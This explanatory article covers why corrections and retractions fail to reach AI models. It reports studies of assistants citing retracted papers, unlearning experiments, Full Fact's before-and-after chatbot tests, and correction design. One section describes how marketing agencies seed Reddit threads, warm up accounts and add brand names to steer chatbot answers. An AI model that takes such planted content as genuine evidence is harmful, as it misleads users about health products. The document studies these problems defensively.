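Training data often lacks even official corrections. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched a public collection of European Union laws for 2,082 errors that the EU had formally corrected. The collection still contained 95.5% of them, because it holds the laws as first published. Gracia also found about 12,200 papers in a large scientific collection that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn. In a sample of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

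Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. When they chose one, it was the wrong version 45% of the time. The study doesn't show that the models learned the errors from these collections, and a separate comparison designed to detect such an effect found none.

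A developer can leave a false claim out of the next model's training data, but existing models need another remedy, such as "unlearning", which means training a model further so that it forgets something specific. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on 141 claims from retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained small models to forget the answers to one set, and then tested the models on both sets.

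One method reduced the accuracy of the model OLMo from 88% to 45% on the first set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second. It had mostly stopped OLMo from answering the particular questions used in the training, without removing the claims themselves. Another method worked on both sets with the model Llama, reducing its accuracy from 85% to 33% on the first and from 76% to 13% on the second. However, it also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%, so it had removed much more than the retracted claims.

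### Retracted papers in assistants' answers

Retractions should be among the easiest corrections for an assistant to find, because journals publish formal notices and the Retraction Watch database collects them. But assistants have often missed them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, none of which mentioned the problems. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

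Tools marketed for research were not reliably better. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an excerpt on beSpacific, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026) tested nine free tools that summer on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for eight of the articles. The three research tools didn't get all five right for any article. The scoring was strict, since calling an article "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, and newer versions may do better. But even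 in the overviews, where the tools only had to avoid presenting a retracted article without a warning, they failed for between two and eight of the 15 articles.

Models without web access do even worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three of them the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. They classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. Their explanations often were that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they were apparently checking the text for a notice instead of recalling one. For three other articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, the models recognized this in eight of nine answers.

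Labeling the text itself also helped in Gracia's experiments. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of a legal passage side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time. The labels nearly gave the answer away, as a correction notice should, but it is difficult to get them onto every copy.

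### Full Fact's tests before and after a correction

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested whether its own corrections reached chatbots. Over five months, it put the same neutral question about each false claim to three versions of Google's Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, once before publishing its fact check and again afterward. It reported 39 major errors. Four of the claims show how the results varied:

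| False claim | Wrong before the fact check | Still wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A video of a march in September 2025 showed one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok, ChatGPT | Grok |
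| A fake picture of Earth behind a moon crater was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | None |

Full Fact lists seven wrong answers that AI assistants gave after publication. Six repeated earlier mistakes, and the seventh was a new one from Grok. Grok had previously attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, and this time it answered that he was not the mayor of New York.

Most of the earlier errors had therefore disappeared, but the test can't show that the fact checks removed them. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims, and companies may have updated their models. Answers also vary from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks and found some of them inconsistent. Some errors would probably have disappeared without any correction. Asking each question on several days before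 and after publication would help separate a lasting change from chance.

Corrections do seem to reach chatbots fairly often, since chatbots rebutted most of the already fact-checked stories in the test by NPR and NewsGuard.

A chatbot can also reject a false story for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro said a video of a market fire was AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact's article. The video was real footage of a 2020 fire in the United Arab Emirates, but its caption was false. Someone who believed Gemini would have rejected the caption but also dismissed a genuine video.

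### When a correction repeats the claim

A correction usually has to state the claim it corrects, so it contains many of the same words. "It is false that Veldra switched to a cheaper battery in the spring" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 to the assistant's answer from day 5. The shared wording helps people who search for the rumor find the correction. But if a search engine shows only a short extract, it may cut off "It is false that", making the correction look like another page that supports the rumor. This can mislead assistants because they often answer from such extracts without opening the page.

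A correction that doesn't mention the rumor, such as "The Veldra 3 has had the same battery since its launch," can't be mistaken for support, but a search for "cheaper battery" may not find it. It is safer to state the fact first and then say in the same sentence that the rumor is false: "The Veldra 3 still has its original battery, so the rumor about a cheaper one is false."

Software that removes copies can also remove corrections. If the cyclist withdraws the guess in a second post, a filter that keeps only the earliest report from each origin will keep the guess and discard the correction. Such a filter therefore needs an exception, so that a withdrawal by the original author replaces the first report.

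An assistant should check a correction as carefully as any other report, since anyone can write "debunked" under a true complaint. A company that wanted to hide its use of a cheaper battery could plant denials. The assistant should ask who issued the correction and how they knew, and not accept it just because it is newer.

### What communities have done

Moderators can remove or label posts, but they usually act to protect their own members and have no control over copies elsewhere. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, went further and stopped accepting new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They did this because companies were using the group to influence chatbots, as 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported. Peptides are short chains of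 amino acids. Some are approved medicines, but sellers also promote others that researchers have tested only in animals.

Members can still discuss the restricted topics in weekly group threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's interviews. One moderator described how marketing agencies post a vague question that many members will want to answer, such as whether vitamin D is worth the hype. Once the thread is popular, the agencies add brand names in comments that look spontaneous. Some first "warm up" their accounts by posting about unrelated subjects for a while.

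Planted posts are hard to recognize, and the moderators worried about punishing honest members by mistake. Reddit said it uses automated tools and human reviewers to remove such content. Google changed its spam policies in May to explicitly cover its AI search features.

Neither article reports whether the restriction changed any chatbot's answers. The restriction may make new promotional threads harder to create, but assistants can still read the old ones. If honest users also write fewer separate posts about peptides, the older promotional posts may make up more of what a search finds. Researchers could test the effect on answers by asking assistants the same questions about peptides before and after such a restriction, and comparing the results with those for a similar group that changed nothing.

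### Fixing an answer or fixing the process

The quickest response to a false answer is to block or replace it, as DuckDuckGo did with the rabies hoax. This makes sense when an answer could hurt someone, for instance by recommending a dangerous dose. But a differently worded question may produce the same error, and other assistants can still read the pages it came from.

Fixing the process means changing how the assistant finds or weighs evidence, so that it also avoids similar errors that nobody has reported. Gracia points out that Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, already provides retraction notices that software can read, and that the EU's legal database links laws to their corrections. An assistant could check these records whenever it fetches a document. After MIT Technology Review's test, Consensus acknowledged that its search engine had lacked good retraction data "until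 recently".

Developers also need to measure whether such a change works. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for research tools:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations used as support)

If a tool gives 20 citations and two are to retracted papers it doesn't flag as retracted, it scores 0.9. Most papers are never retracted, so nearly every tool would score well on ordinary topics, and the test has to focus on topics with many retractions. The score also misses retracted claims that a model repeats from memory, because an answer with no citations gets a perfect 1.

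Rumors have no equivalent of Crossref. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving models selected high-quality evidence improved their fact-checking more than extra reasoning or web search did. But somebody has to produce that evidence first, which is unlikely to happen for a claim about a bicycle lamp.

After correcting the Veldra answer, a developer should ask the assistant about the battery in several ways, and about other products with similar rumors. The test should also include a few true complaints that began with a single owner, because an assistant that now dismisses everything from forums would pass the first two checks.
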